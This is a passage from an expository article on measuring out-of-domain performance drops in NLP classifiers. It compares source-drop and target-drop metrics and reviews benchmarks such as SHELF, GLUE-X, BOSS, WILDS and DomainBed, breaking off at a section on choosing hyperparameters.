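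The paper suggests that the asymmetry may arise because COLING is more varied and so produces better general classifiers, or because COLING is harder. The target drops favour the second explanation. In-domain F1 is about 80 on COLING and over 95 on PAN CLEF. XGBoost's target drop on COLING is therefore about 13 points, while on PAN CLEF the classifiers trained on COLING score at least 12 points below those trained on PAN CLEF. Training on the wrong dataset thus lowers F1 by a similar amount in both directions, even though the source drops are about 30 points and zero.

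The target drop can also be negative. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) predicted experts' ratings of counselling sessions, a scoring task rather than classification, and measured rank correlation with the experts. A system trained on the other corpora reached an average correlation of 0.533, against 0.420 for one trained on the corpus it was tested on. Some of that lead came from having more training sessions, but with the number of sessions matched, the system trained on other corpora still led by 0.506 to 0.420. The matched training sets had between 42 and 68 sessions, and a target in-domain score depends on the target's training data, so the result may be due more to small samples than to anything about counselling.

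### The Calderon grids

For seven language tasks, Calderon and colleagues trained and tested on every pair of domains, using 21 models and covering over 14,000 domain shifts. The average drop was about 2 to 3 points in sentiment classification and about 1.5 in natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). It was over 20 in aspect-based sentiment analysis, which concerns the particular features a review praises or criticises.

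Vocabulary is a plausible reason for the gap. "Excellent" and "terrible" mean much the same in any review, but reviewers comment on different features of a laptop than of a restaurant. Whatever the reason, quoting one typical figure for the drop in performance between domains would be a mistake, even when all the experiments share the same design.

The worst shifts produced drops far above these averages. These drops matter more to a user than the average, since someone who deploys a classifier on a new forum faces one shift, not the mean of 30. But the worst source drop in a grid is also the most likely to be inflated, because it tends to occur when moving from the easiest domain to the hardest.

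The total of 14,000 also makes the evidence about domains look larger than it is, because each pair of domains is counted again for every model. Six domains make only 30 ordered pairs, and a single unusual domain appears in 10 of them. Adding models makes the comparison between them more reliable, but only adding domains helps predict results on a new domain.

Calderon and colleagues found that the cross-domain score (ST) follows the target in-domain score (TT) more closely than the source one. This is partly because ST equals TT minus the target drop. If target drops are 2 or 3 points and the domains differ in difficulty by 10, ST will almost inevitably follow TT. Still, the pattern means that a high score on an easy source domain is weak evidence of how well a classifier will do on a hard target. They conclude that a large source drop often reflects a move to a harder domain rather than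 a special failure to transfer.

The experiments also included few-shot models, which are large language models given a handful of labelled examples in the prompt, here from the source domain, and no further training. Fine-tuned models, which train on the source data, scored higher in-domain, but few-shot models often beat them across domains. The few-shot models were of the GPT-4 generation, so this comparison is dated.

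Newer few-shot models should also show small drops across domains. A handful of examples can't tie a model very closely to a source domain, so replacing them with examples from another domain shouldn't change the score much. Because a small drop is almost guaranteed, it doesn't make the few-shot model the better choice. If a fine-tuned model scores 92 in-domain and 85 across domains, and a few-shot model scores 84 and 82, the few-shot model has the smaller drop but scores lower on both tests.

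### Transfer loss and its ratio

The target reference is much older than the name "target drop". Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, studied sentiment across types of product, and their Amazon reviews became the usual data for testing every pair of domains. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*, compared methods on these reviews by "transfer loss", which they already called the standard metric. Transfer loss is the error of a classifier trained on S and tested on T, minus the error of a baseline trained and tested on T.

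The baseline is always a linear classifier on raw word features, whatever method is under test, whereas the target drop compares a method with itself. Glorot and colleagues' method learned new features from unlabelled reviews of all the domains, including the target, then trained a linear classifier on source labels. For every target domain, it had a negative transfer loss from one of the sources. They attribute this to the quality of the features, so a negative value needn't mean that the source was better training data than the target, since the same features with target labels might have done even better.

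Their first grid had four domains, each with 1,600 training reviews and 400 test reviews, half of them positive. Across the 12 pairs of different training and test domains, average error was 24.3% for the baseline and 16.7% for the new method. With 400 test reviews and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of one score is 2 percentage points, so a drop of 2 or 3 points on a single pair could easily be noise. An average over 12 pairs is less noisy, but it is not 12 times as informative as one pair because the pairs share four test sets.

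The second grid had 22 domains and was not balanced. Training sets ranged from 362 reviews of automotive products to 10,625 reviews of books, and the share of negative reviews ranged from 8% for music to 38% for software. The baseline's average error was 14.5%, lower than on the balanced grid. This doesn't show that transfer became easier with more domains, because error can also be low when most reviews have the same label. Labeling every music review positive, for example, gives an error of about 8%.

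Glorot and colleagues argued that averaging transfer losses is uninformative when domains differ this much, so they averaged the ratio of transfer error to the baseline's in-domain error instead. If error rises from 5% to 10% on one target and from 25% to 30% on another, the transfer loss is 5 points on both, but the ratios are 2.0 and 1.2. However, a target with almost no in-domain error can dominate the average ratio.

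Glorot and colleagues also found that the new features improved transfer even though they made the domains easier to tell apart, which counts against the idea that domains must look alike for transfer to work. They estimated the divergence between each pair of domains with a domain classifier, as Ben-David and colleagues did. With the new features, there was much less overlap between the features the classifiers used to identify the product and those they used to identify the sentiment. Many of the differences that raised the divergence therefore had little to do with the label, like the "To:" field in newsgroup posts.

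A divergence of this kind also has one value per pair of domains, whereas a source drop has two, one for each direction, so the divergence can't explain why the drop is small in one direction and large in the other. Anyone who correlates divergence with drops should average the two directions first. The average removes the difference in difficulty between the domains and is the same for source and target drops.

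### A grid of three library corpora

The drops can be far larger when the domains have separate origins. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) is a benchmark of 62,899 documents that language models wrote, each with an assigned subject, genre and audience. To test whether scores on it apply to human text, Bommarito trained a classifier on it and on two other corpora: 3,016 passages from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly old books, and 4,924 English catalogue records from LCSHBench. All three use the same 21 subject classes from the Library of Congress.

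The classifier was the same simple one throughout, a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give more weight to words found in few documents. It has no prior training on language, so it can't have met the test texts before. These are its macro-F1 scores:

| Trained on | Tested on SHELF | Tested on Gutenberg | Tested on LCSHBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | 0.8796 | 0.3193 | 0.4078 |
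| Gutenberg | 0.2823 | 0.5101 | 0.2135 |
| LCSHBench | 0.4458 | 0.2800 | 0.5559 |

The score falls 56 points, from 0.88 in the source domain to 0.32 on Gutenberg. About two-thirds of that drop comes from Gutenberg being a harder corpus, since even a classifier trained on Gutenberg scores only 0.51 there. For each of the six shifts, subtracting the outside classifier's score from the source and target in-domain scores gives the two drops in points. Dividing the outside classifier's score by the target in-domain score gives the share of that score it keeps.

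| Shift | Source drop | Target drop | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF to Gutenberg | 56.0 | 19.1 | 63% |
| SHELF to LCSHBench | 47.2 | 14.8 | 73% |
| Gutenberg to LCSHBench | 29.7 | 34.2 | 38% |
| LCSHBench to Gutenberg | 27.6 | 23.0 | 55% |
| Gutenberg to SHELF | 22.8 | 59.7 | 32% |
| LCSHBench to SHELF | 11.0 | 43.4 | 51% |

The source drops and target drops in the table necessarily have the same average, 32.4 points, but the six shifts rank in almost the reverse order on the two measures. LCSHBench to SHELF has the smallest source drop but the second-largest target drop, because a classifier trained on SHELF scores nearly twice as high on SHELF as one trained on LCSHBench.

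The target drop also reflects more than robustness, because it can't exceed the score achieved by training on the target corpus. That limit is 51 points on Gutenberg and 88 on SHELF. The share kept adjusts for this difference. By that measure, the classifier trained on SHELF keeps the most and the one trained on Gutenberg the least, whichever corpus each is tested on.

Some of SHELF's advantage comes from its larger training set, since the grid did not equalize the amount of training data. When Bommarito cut every corpus to 3,016 documents, the SHELF classifier scored 0.8052 in domain and 0.2341 on Gutenberg. Gutenberg had 3,016 passages to begin with, so its in-domain score should stay near 0.51. Against that score, the target drop rises from 19 points to about 28, and the share kept falls from 63% to 46%. The source drop hardly changed, from 56 to 57 points, so it did not show how much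 the extra training data had helped transfer.

Length doesn't explain the difference in difficulty. With every document cut to its first 200 words, in-domain scores were 0.85 on SHELF, 0.45 on Gutenberg and 0.55 on LCSHBench. Label words explain little of it either. SHELF documents contain the name of their own subject class about three times as often as Gutenberg passages do, but when Bommarito deleted such words and retested 21 models, the average gap between their SHELF and Gutenberg scores shrank only from 36.6 points to 34.4. Machine-written text can't be the whole problem, because the lowest score in the grid came from training on one human-written corpus and testing on the other. Bommarito points to differences in form and cataloguing practice between book passages and catalogue records.

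In these six shifts, the cross-domain score doesn't clearly follow the target's difficulty as it did for Calderon and colleagues. Its correlation is 0.35 with the target in-domain score and 0.41 with the source in-domain score, but six shifts are too few for either figure to mean much. A weak relationship is roughly what one would expect when target drops reach 15 to 60 points, because drops that large outweigh the differences in difficulty. The grid also uses only one classifier, and Bommarito notes that another might lose a different amount.

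Models' rankings changed less between corpora than their scores did. Bommarito ranked 24 embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for a classifier to use, on each corpus. The rank correlation was 0.87 between SHELF and Gutenberg, 0.77 between SHELF and LCSHBench, and 0.96 between the two human-written corpora. But these appear to be rankings of in-domain scores, with a new classifier fitted on each corpus. The models average 0.43 on Gutenberg in the label-word test, well above what the simple classifier gets there after training on other corpora. A library could reasonably use SHELF to choose an embedding model and then train a classifier on its own records, but the rankings don't show which classifier trained on SHELF would work best on those records without retraining.

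### When nobody has labels for the target

The target drop is open to the same objection as λ, because a user with enough labelled target data to compute TT would not need to transfer a classifier. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that the TT score is usually unavailable in practice.

The source drop also needs target labels, because ST requires a labelled target test set, but it needs fewer of them. In the four-domain Amazon grid, ST takes 400 labelled target reviews and TT takes another 1,600. Doing without target labels looks unpromising. *ODP-Bench* (2025) used 29 image datasets to compare 10 algorithms that predict a model's performance on new, unlabelled data. The algorithms worked on artificial corruptions but did poorly on the varied shifts that occur naturally. Text may differ, but there is no obvious reason for it to be easier.

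So the objection is right about deployment, but it is a weak argument against using the target drop in research, where the labels already exist. The source drop is useful to users because it measures how far performance will fall short of the published score. If a moderation team expected 90 and gets 75, it has a problem whether or not the forum is intrinsically hard. The target drop helps the team decide what to do next. If it is large, labelling local data should help, and if it is small, the team needs a better method, clearer label definitions or lower expectations.

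A team with 400 labelled posts can roughly estimate its own in-domain score by training on 320, testing on the other 80, and rotating until every post has been tested. This score will probably be lower than a full training set would give. If it already matches the imported classifier's score, more local labels are likely to be worth collecting. If it falls well short, the test is largely inconclusive, because 320 posts may be too few.

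A less obvious objection, which also applies in research, is that a high target in-domain score may come from a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in that dataset but not in general. Suppose that in one collection nearly every sentence about abortion is an argument and nearly every sentence about sport isn't. A classifier trained there can score well by recognizing the topic. A classifier that learned the structure of arguments from another dataset will score lower, and the grid will show a target drop for it even though it learned the better rule. TT is therefore a fair reference only to the extent that one trusts the target dataset.

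### Slices of one collection

Many grids use domains from a single source. The Amazon domains cover different products, but they share a website, a type of customer and a labelling scheme. This keeps the experiment clean, because P(Y|X) barely changes between domains and λ in the divergence bound should be small. It also excludes many of the problems that arise when a classifier is applied to data that somebody else collected.

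Separately built datasets often give much larger drops, as in *SHELF*. *How different is different?*, a study of 12 datasets for named entity recognition (marking the names of people, places and organisations in text), reports a fall of 63 F1 points from OntoNotes, a broad mixed corpus, to the email collection CEREC, even though the two share labels. Both studies differ from the sentiment grids in task, metric and model as well as in origin, so they don't prove that origin causes the larger drops. A fair test would build both kinds of grid for the same task.

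In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) tested four language models on 17 separately built English datasets for deciding whether a sentence is an argument. The models scored well on familiar datasets but markedly worse on unseen ones, though training on several datasets together helped. Sentence structure was similar across the datasets, and function words such as "because" overlapped by more than 73%, but overall vocabularies overlapped by only 7 to 36%. The models relied to varying degrees on content words, which are tied to a dataset's topics rather than to argument in general.

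Most of the 17 datasets label claims, but they also differ in how they define one, some as a stance on an issue and others as a conclusion. Arguments make up 2% of the sentences in one dataset and 83% in another. A drop between two such datasets may therefore come from differences in topic, definition or the share of arguments. Using the target drop removes only the effect of testing on different class shares. Where definitions differ, the classifier trained on the target's own labels has an advantage that no improvement in transfer can overcome.

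Grids also need a lot of labelled data, because every domain must have enough labels for training as well as testing. Feger and colleagues began with 52 datasets and kept the 17 that had reproducible yes-or-no labels for sentences and enough examples of each class. Together these hold about 345,000 labelled sentences. Few tasks have anything close to that much data. This is probably one reason why most research on robustness, as Calderon and colleagues complain, relies on test sets chosen to be hard and reports only the source drop.

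## Benchmarks with one training set and several outside test sets

Instead of running a full grid, an experimenter can train a classifier on one dataset and score it, without further training, on several datasets that other people collected. The datasets must share a set of labels and a metric. With three outside test sets, the experimenter trains one classifier instead of four, and each outside set needs only enough labelled text to measure a score.

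The drawback of this design is that it provides no target in-domain score, so the experimenter can usually compute only a source drop. This is a serious loss when judging a single classifier, but a smaller one when comparing two. If classifier A gets 80 and classifier B gets 75 on the same outside test set, A is ahead by 5 points however hard the set is.

### Older and pretrained models on seven datasets

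Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, built a benchmark from seven datasets. They split some by metadata, such as restaurant reviews by cuisine, and paired others, such as the short professional film reviews of SST-2 with the long amateur ones of IMDb. Four datasets concern sentiment, and the rest cover sentence similarity, natural language inference and reading comprehension. The 13 models ranged from those based on word counts to pretrained transformers, which are language models such as BERT and RoBERTa that first learn from large amounts of unlabelled text and are then trained on a task.

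The appendix to *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* gives these accuracies for models trained on IMDb:

| Model | IMDb | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 85.9 | 78.3 |
| LSTM on word2vec vectors | 89.9 | 63.7 |
| BERT Base | 91.8 | 87.6 |
| RoBERTa | 94.3 | 91.0 |

The LSTM, a neural network that reads a text word by word, beats the word-count model by 4 points on IMDb but trails it by almost 15 on SST-2, so someone choosing between them on in-domain accuracy would pick the worse model for SST-2. The pretrained models' accuracy drops by only 3 or 4 points, and on some shifts it doesn't drop at all. BERT Base, trained on sentence pairs from telephone conversations, got 81.4% on other pairs from telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

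Larger versions of BERT did not have smaller drops out of domain. Hendrycks and colleagues think more varied pretraining data helps, because RoBERTa was trained on more text than BERT Large and held up better. They point out that the quantity of text can't be the whole explanation, since BERT was trained on about 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the GloVe word vectors in some of the older, more fragile models were trained on 840 billion.

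The reading comprehension models were trained on either CNN or Daily Mail articles and tested on both, so both the source drop and the target drop can be calculated. The oldest model scored 39.0 on CNN and 29.7 on Daily Mail when trained on CNN, and 30.8 on Daily Mail and 36.9 on CNN when trained on Daily Mail. The source drops, which compare one trained model's scores on the two test sets, are 9 points and minus 6. The target drops, which compare the two trained models on the same test set, are only about 1 and 2 points. Nearly all of the apparent loss from CNN to Daily Mail, and all of the apparent gain in the other direction, comes from Daily Mail being harder.

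### Mean scores and worst-domain scores

A benchmark with several test sets also needs a rule for combining their scores. A mean of 80 can come from three scores of 80 or from 95, 95 and 50. Reporting the lowest score reveals the 50, but like the worst source drop in a grid, it tends to reflect the hardest domain. Adding a test set can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the minimum tends to be lower on benchmarks with more test sets.

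*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets from medicine, satellite imaging and other fields. It uses DistilBERT and worst-case scores for both of its natural-language tasks.

| Dataset | Task | Average accuracy | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Is an online comment toxic? | 92.2 | 56.0, for the worst demographic group |
| Amazon | How many stars did the reviewer give? | 71.9 | 53.8, for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |

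Neither gap is a cross-domain drop in the sense used here. Each CivilComments group consists of comments that mention a particular identity, such as Christian or Black, and all the groups appear in the training data. The worst-case score is also a different metric from the average. It is the lowest true positive or true negative rate across the eight groups. The toxicity filter in the first section had 93% accuracy and 60% recall, a 33-point gap with no demographic groups involved. Some of the 36-point gap on CivilComments may also come from the difference between metrics.

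The Amazon test reviews come from people absent from the training data, but that doesn't explain why the model does worse on some reviewers than others. Koh and colleagues found similar differences between reviewers whether or not the model had seen them before.

Chance accounts for much of this kind of gap. In a similar experiment on Yelp, with 25 test reviews per reviewer, average accuracy was 71.5%, and accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer was 56.0%. If every reviewer had been equally easy to predict, the 10th percentile would still have been only 60.1%, so chance alone would produce about 11 points of the 15.5-point gap. A worst-case score should be reported with a baseline like this one, and the separate scores are more useful than the average or the worst-case score.

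### GLUE-X and its human baseline

The GenBench project's 2022 review, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, found that the field had no standard data or procedure for testing generalisation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) presented *GLUE-X* as a first attempt to provide such a standard. It keeps the training sets of GLUE, a popular collection of English language tasks, and adds 15 outside test sets. They also paid people to read instructions and a few in-domain examples, then label 1,000 texts from each outside set.

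ELECTRA-large, another pretrained transformer, had the highest average of the models they fine-tuned. Its outside scores in the published version are:

| Task and training set | Outside test sets | Humans | ELECTRA-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, SST-2 | IMDb, Yelp, Amazon, Flipkart | 92.4 | 94.7 |
| Inference, MNLI | MNLI mismatched, SNLI, SICK | 84.1 | 76.9 |
| Question-answer inference, QNLI | NewsQA | 81.1 | 80.4 |
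| Entailment, RTE | SciTail, HANS | 86.5 | 78.7 |
| Paraphrase, MRPC | QQP, Twitter | 79.3 | 70.0 |
| Paraphrase, QQP | MRPC, Twitter | 78.5 | 77.2 |
| Similarity, STS-B | SICK | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| Grammaticality, CoLA | Grammar Test | 59.0 | 37.9 |
| Mean | | 80.14 | 74.62 |

On the original GLUE tests the model averages 89.2 and humans 87.1. It therefore leads by 2 points in-domain and trails by 5.5 outside.

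The size of that deficit depends on the version of *GLUE-X*. A preprint with 13 outside test sets reports the same model average but a human average of 81.31, which puts humans 6.7 points ahead. The human scores on three tasks changed between the versions, by as much as 7 points on QQP, and a footnote in both says those three are still being adjusted.

The deficit is also uneven across tasks, which the mean doesn't show. Nearly half of it comes from grammaticality, which has only one outside test set and uses a different metric, the Matthews correlation coefficient. Without that task, the human lead falls to 3.3 points. On sentiment, the task closest to ordinary document classification, the model beats the humans on outside data.

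### How BOSS picks its test sets

High scores like those on sentiment might mean that models transfer well or that the tests are too easy. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, believe the tests are too easy. They complain that earlier benchmarks chose datasets by popularity, and they built a suite called BOSS by explicit rules:

1. The training set must be large and varied.
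2. The outside sets must come from different kinds of source, at most one from each, and have low semantic similarity to the training set and to one another.
3. Among the remaining candidates from a source, the one on which a trained model's score falls furthest has priority.

| Task | Training set | Outside test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon | DynaSent, SemEval, SST |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments | AdvCivil, Implicit Hate, ToxiGen |
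| Natural language inference | MNLI | ANLI, ContractNLI, WANLI |
| Named entity recognition | Few-NERD | CoNLL, E-NER, WNUT |
| Question answering | SQuAD | AdversarialQA, NewsQA, SearchQA |

For sentiment, they started with seven datasets and chose Amazon for training because its reviews cover 29 product categories. To measure similarity, they turned each text into a vector, averaged the vectors within each dataset and took the cosine between the averages, multiplied by 100. They then trained T5-large, a pretrained model, on Amazon, where it scored 90.9, and tested it on the other six:

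| Candidate | Kind of text | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy | Chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | Product reviews | 86 | 95.6 | No |
| DynaSent | Adversarial sentences | 57 | 47.4 | Yes |
| Yelp | Business reviews | 49 | 89.3 | No |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 37 | 92.7 | No |
| SST | Film reviews | 34 | 75.2 | Yes |
| SemEval | Tweets | 25 | 49.9 | Yes |

The two selection criteria don't agree well. DynaSent produces the largest drop, yet by this measure it is closer to Amazon than Yelp or IMDb are, and the model loses hardly any accuracy on those two. DynaSent and Yelp are also very similar to each other, at 89, but the model's accuracy differs between them by 42 points. Unlike Yelp, DynaSent consists of sentences chosen because they are hard to classify, plus more hard sentences that people wrote with a model in the loop. AdvCivil, ANLI and AdversarialQA are adversarial too, so a low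 score on any of these four sets is more like the result of an adversarial test than a measure of how a classifier would do on an ordinary new website.

### Do hard test sets exaggerate the problem?

The choice of test sets decides the headline. T5-large averages 57.5 on the three sets that BOSS includes and 92.5 on the three it leaves out. One could report that the same classifier loses 33 points outside its domain or that it loses nothing. (The contrast is a little unfair, because DSC and IMDb have no neutral class and so are easier.)

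Calderon and colleagues criticise the use of hard test sets and source drops, which are misleading in combination. Choosing the test sets with the largest source drops favours sets that are hard for every classifier as well as sets where transfer fails. Using the source drop to measure fragility then counts both kinds of difficulty as fragility. Training a T5 on DynaSent's own examples would help separate general difficulty from failed transfer.

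For WILDS, Koh and colleagues also selected shifts that caused large drops, but they published results for some of the shifts they rejected. They trained BERT on Amazon reviews of books, films, home goods and electronics, and it scored 75.4% on those categories. On unseen product categories, it scored from 69.4% for luxury beauty to 91.2% for gift cards, and it beat its in-domain score on most of them. When tested on reviews written after 2013, a model trained on reviews up to that year scored at most 1.1 points lower than one trained on the later years.

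Some of these rejected shifts were harmful, however. On clothing, the model scored 75.2%, only 0.2 points below its score in its own domain (the source drop), but a model trained on clothing reviews scored 83.0%, which is 7.8 points higher (the target drop). The target drop was 2 points on pet supplies and smaller or absent on most other categories, though some of the comparison models had much less training data, which may have made the drop look smaller than it was.

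Yuan and colleagues are right that easy test sets can't separate good classifiers, since they all score about 90 on them. Hard sets are better for ranking. But the drop on BOSS doesn't estimate how much performance a typical user will lose, because the test sets were selected partly for showing such a drop. Estimating that loss would require choosing domains without looking at the scores.

### Weighting texts by their distance from the source

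Seegmiller, Gatto and Preum (2024), in *Depth F1*, argue that a whole dataset is too coarse a unit. Many texts in a target set may resemble the training data, and a classifier can earn a good F1 on those while failing on the rest. They imagine a disease classifier that reads mostly familiar clinical notes and misses the few that describe a rare cancer. Their metric gives more weight to unfamiliar texts:

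1. Turn every text into a vector with SBERT, a model that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.
2. Compute each text's depth, D(t), which is 2 minus its average cosine distance from the source texts. A high depth means that the text is typical of the source.
3. Find the source text with the greatest depth, s₀.
4. Give each target text the weight w(t) = [D(s₀) − D(t)] / Σ[D(s₀) − D(t)], where the sum runs over all target texts.
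5. Compute F1 as usual, but count each text as w(t) instead of 1.

In one pair of domains, the source is reviews of mobile phones and accessories, and the target is reviews of baby products. A review that recommends some "protectors" has a depth of 1.23, because it could almost be about phone cases. A review of a bowl that is hard for a child to throw has a depth of 0.94. If the greatest source depth were 1.30, the differences from it would be 0.07 and 0.36, so the bowl review would count about five times as much. A cut-off, λ, makes the test stricter by removing the most familiar texts. For example, λ = 50 leaves only the less familiar half.

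Seegmiller and colleagues simulated two classifiers on this pair to show what plain F1 can miss. Classifier A is equally accurate on every text, while B is less accurate on less familiar texts.

| Simulated classifier | F1 | Depth F1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.822 | 0.829 |
| B | 0.833 | 0.809 |

B has the higher F1 but the lower Depth F1, which falls to 0.744 at λ = 50. Tests of four real methods on eight source-target pairs showed the same decline in many cases. One prompted model did worse on the less familiar Yelp reviews, while a fine-tuned model's performance stayed about the same.

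The metric has the same weakness as the source drop, since an unfamiliar text may also be hard. The bowl review gives four stars but includes a complaint, so even a classifier trained on baby products might get it wrong. Unfamiliar texts can also be easy. One simple classifier improved on the film reviews furthest from its training data, and Seegmiller and colleagues found those reviews easier in general. That improvement was measured on only 100 texts, which gives a standard error of about 5 points at 60% accuracy, so it may also be noise. Computing Depth F1 for a classifier trained on the target would show how much of a decline comes from difficulty.

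The weights also depend on the encoder. BOSS's similarity scores failed to predict the drop on DynaSent, which is a reason for caution, although those scores come from a different encoder and compare whole datasets. A weight can even be negative if a target text is more typical of the source than any source text is. Depth F1 is probably best used to find texts that deserve a closer look.

### Fine-tuned and prompted models on BOSS

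Yuan and colleagues used BOSS to test robustness methods and to study how in-domain scores relate to scores on outside test sets, but their most quoted result compares fine-tuned classifiers with prompted language models. In the table below, the prompted model is OpenAI's text-davinci-003, with a few examples from the training set in its prompt. The last two columns give the mean and minimum scores over the three outside sets.

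| Task | Classifier | In-domain | Outside mean | Outside minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Fine-tuned T5, smaller | 90.9 | 57.5 | 47.4 |
| Sentiment | Fine-tuned T5-3B | 90.6 | 58.7 | 50.9 |
| Sentiment | Prompted | 84.6 | 73.7 | 68.9 |
| Toxicity | Fine-tuned T5, smaller | 88.6 | 59.6 | 50.7 |
| Toxicity | Fine-tuned T5-3B | 86.3 | 64.8 | 60.8 |
| Toxicity | Prompted | 78.2 | 68.3 | 62.0 |
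| Inference | Fine-tuned T5, smaller | 89.4 | 45.5 | 36.2 |
| Inference | Fine-tuned T5-3B | 90.6 | 51.9 | 44.6 |
| Inference | Prompted | 71.2 | 53.2 | 50.9 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does better than prompting in-domain but worse out of domain. Prompting's out-of-domain lead ranges from 15 points on sentiment to about 1 on inference, where the fine-tuned T5-3B beats the prompted model by 12 points on one of the three test sets.

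The selection rule also biases BOSS's comparison of fine-tuned models with others, because it favours datasets on which a fine-tuned model did badly. It excluded Yelp and IMDb, where the fine-tuned T5-large scored about 90 and a prompted model would have had little room to score higher.

The toxicity scores are the hardest to interpret. Another prompted model, T0-3B, got 10.6% on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil, while LLaMA-7B with examples got 89.7% and 20.2%. On each dataset, the two models' accuracies add up to about 100%, as they would if T0-3B flagged nearly everything as toxic and LLaMA-7B flagged nearly nothing. If so, about 10% of Civil Comments and 80% of AdvCivil are toxic. Flagging nothing would then beat every classifier in the table on Civil Comments, the in-domain test set, and flagging everything would beat all of them on AdvCivil. When prevalence differs this much, accuracy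 can't show which classifier recognises toxicity best. The paper also gives a second set of scores for the smaller toxicity classifier, with a mean of 63.4 instead of 59.6 on the outside test sets.

One result supports the earlier expectation that a prompted model would have a small target drop. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the Amazon examples in the prompt for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo with examples from the target's own training data, the model's accuracy went from 77.2 to 79.1 on DynaSent, from 65.3 to 66.8 on SemEval and from 75.1 to 75.0 on SST.

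All of these language models are several generations old, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still describes BOSS as a notable effort to build a harder and broader suite. Newer evaluations sometimes use the term "OOD robustness" for something quite different. *aiXamine* (2025), a safety-testing platform, measures it by rewording sentences from SST-2 in ten ways, through word substitutions and paraphrases. Rewording doesn't change the topics or the original annotation, so a high score there doesn't update the BOSS result. Updating it would require testing a current language model and a newly fine-tuned classifier on the same BOSS texts.

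### What is out of domain for a model trained on the web?

The meaning of "out of domain" is clear for a classifier trained only on its labelled training set. But a pretrained model has also been trained on much of the public web, which may include the target domain. Yang and colleagues note in *GLUE-X* that the term is hard to define for large language models whose developers don't disclose the training text. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which of their datasets are new to the models they prompted, and that memorised test data could inflate the scores.

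A model's score depends partly on the text it was trained on. If that text included other Yelp reviews, the model has had something like the unlabelled target data of domain adaptation, which helps on Yelp but won't help on a company's private messages. If it included the test reviews with their labels, the score partly measures memorisation. A model that has memorised 20% of a test set and gets 70% of the rest right will score 76%. Fine-tuned classifiers have this problem too, because they start from pretrained models. Some of the robustness that Hendrycks and colleagues credit to varied pretraining data may exist because the outside test sets were more similar to RoBERTa's training data than to an LSTM's.

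A prompted model may not have a source domain. If nobody trained it on Amazon reviews in particular, its Amazon score is one more test result, and the difference between 84.6 on Amazon and 73.7 elsewhere mostly measures how hard the datasets are for it. That difference isn't comparable to a fine-tuned model's drop outside its training domain. The two models' scores on each test set are still directly comparable if neither model has seen the answers.

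Yuan and colleagues conclude that only a shift in time is certain, so tests need data released after a model's training text was collected. Their own datasets were public by mid-2023, so they no longer meet this requirement for current models. Using newer data also introduces a shift over time, but the WILDS experiments suggest its effect is small for reviews, about 1 point on Amazon and 3 on Yelp over several years.

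An experimenter can check whether a model has memorised test texts by collecting texts published on the same website before and after the model's cut-off date, and testing both this model and an older one that has seen neither batch. If the older model does equally well on both batches and the newer one does worse on the later texts, the newer model has probably seen some of the earlier ones.

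## Comparing methods under the same conditions

Researchers have published dozens of training methods meant to help classifiers on new domains, and the usual evidence for each is that it beat the scores in earlier papers. Those papers often used different datasets, networks and tuning rules, so a fair comparison requires rerunning the old and new methods under the same conditions.

### Plain training against its rivals

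Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods for training image classifiers under the same conditions in 2020, and their protocol works just as well for text. Their software, DomainBed, included nine algorithms and seven datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and cartoons. They trained on all of a dataset's domains but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each domain. Including the tuning runs, they trained the 45,900 networks mentioned earlier.

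The baseline was plain training (empirical risk minimisation), which pools the training domains and minimises the average error. The other eight methods use each example's domain label or alter the training in other ways. CORAL, for example, adjusts the network's features until their means and covariances match across domains. IRM trains the network to produce features for which the same linear classifier is best in every training domain.

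Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no other method beat plain training by more than one point on average, under any of the three rules they used to choose settings. Plain training also beat the best earlier published result on all four datasets where they made that comparison. On Office-Home, for example, it scored 67.5%, compared with 65.5% for the earlier result.

The DomainBed study later grew to fourteen algorithms and 58,000 networks. One of the added algorithms, RSC, had a published accuracy of 87.8% on the dataset PACS, 2.3 points above plain training. In DomainBed, RSC got 85.2% and plain training got 85.5%. The published RSC result also came from a ResNet-50, the network used in DomainBed, so network size probably doesn't explain why RSC lost its lead.

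Replacing a ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised the average accuracy of plain training by 5.3 points on the five datasets that used these networks. On the same datasets, CORAL, the best competing method, beat plain training by 1.3 points. A paper that introduced a new algorithm together with a larger network could therefore report a gain of six or seven points, most of it from the network.

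The expanded study still reports that no rival leads by more than one point, but under one of its three selection rules, CORAL averages 65.0% and plain training 63.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement over plain training, though they recommend CORAL as an alternative. Under the highest-scoring rule that uses no target data, CORAL equalled or beat plain training on all seven datasets. It may well have a small real advantage, but some of its lead is probably luck, because it is the best of thirteen rivals.

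The near-ties arise partly because most of the competing methods have settings that turn them into plain training, such as a penalty weight of zero, so careful tuning pulls them towards the same score. DomainBed is good evidence that these methods add little to a well-tuned baseline on these images, but it can't rule out that a method works on other data.

### Three rules for choosing settings

Suppose a researcher has reviews of books, films and laptops for training, will test on tweets, and has 20 candidate settings to choose from. DomainBed's three rules would work like this:

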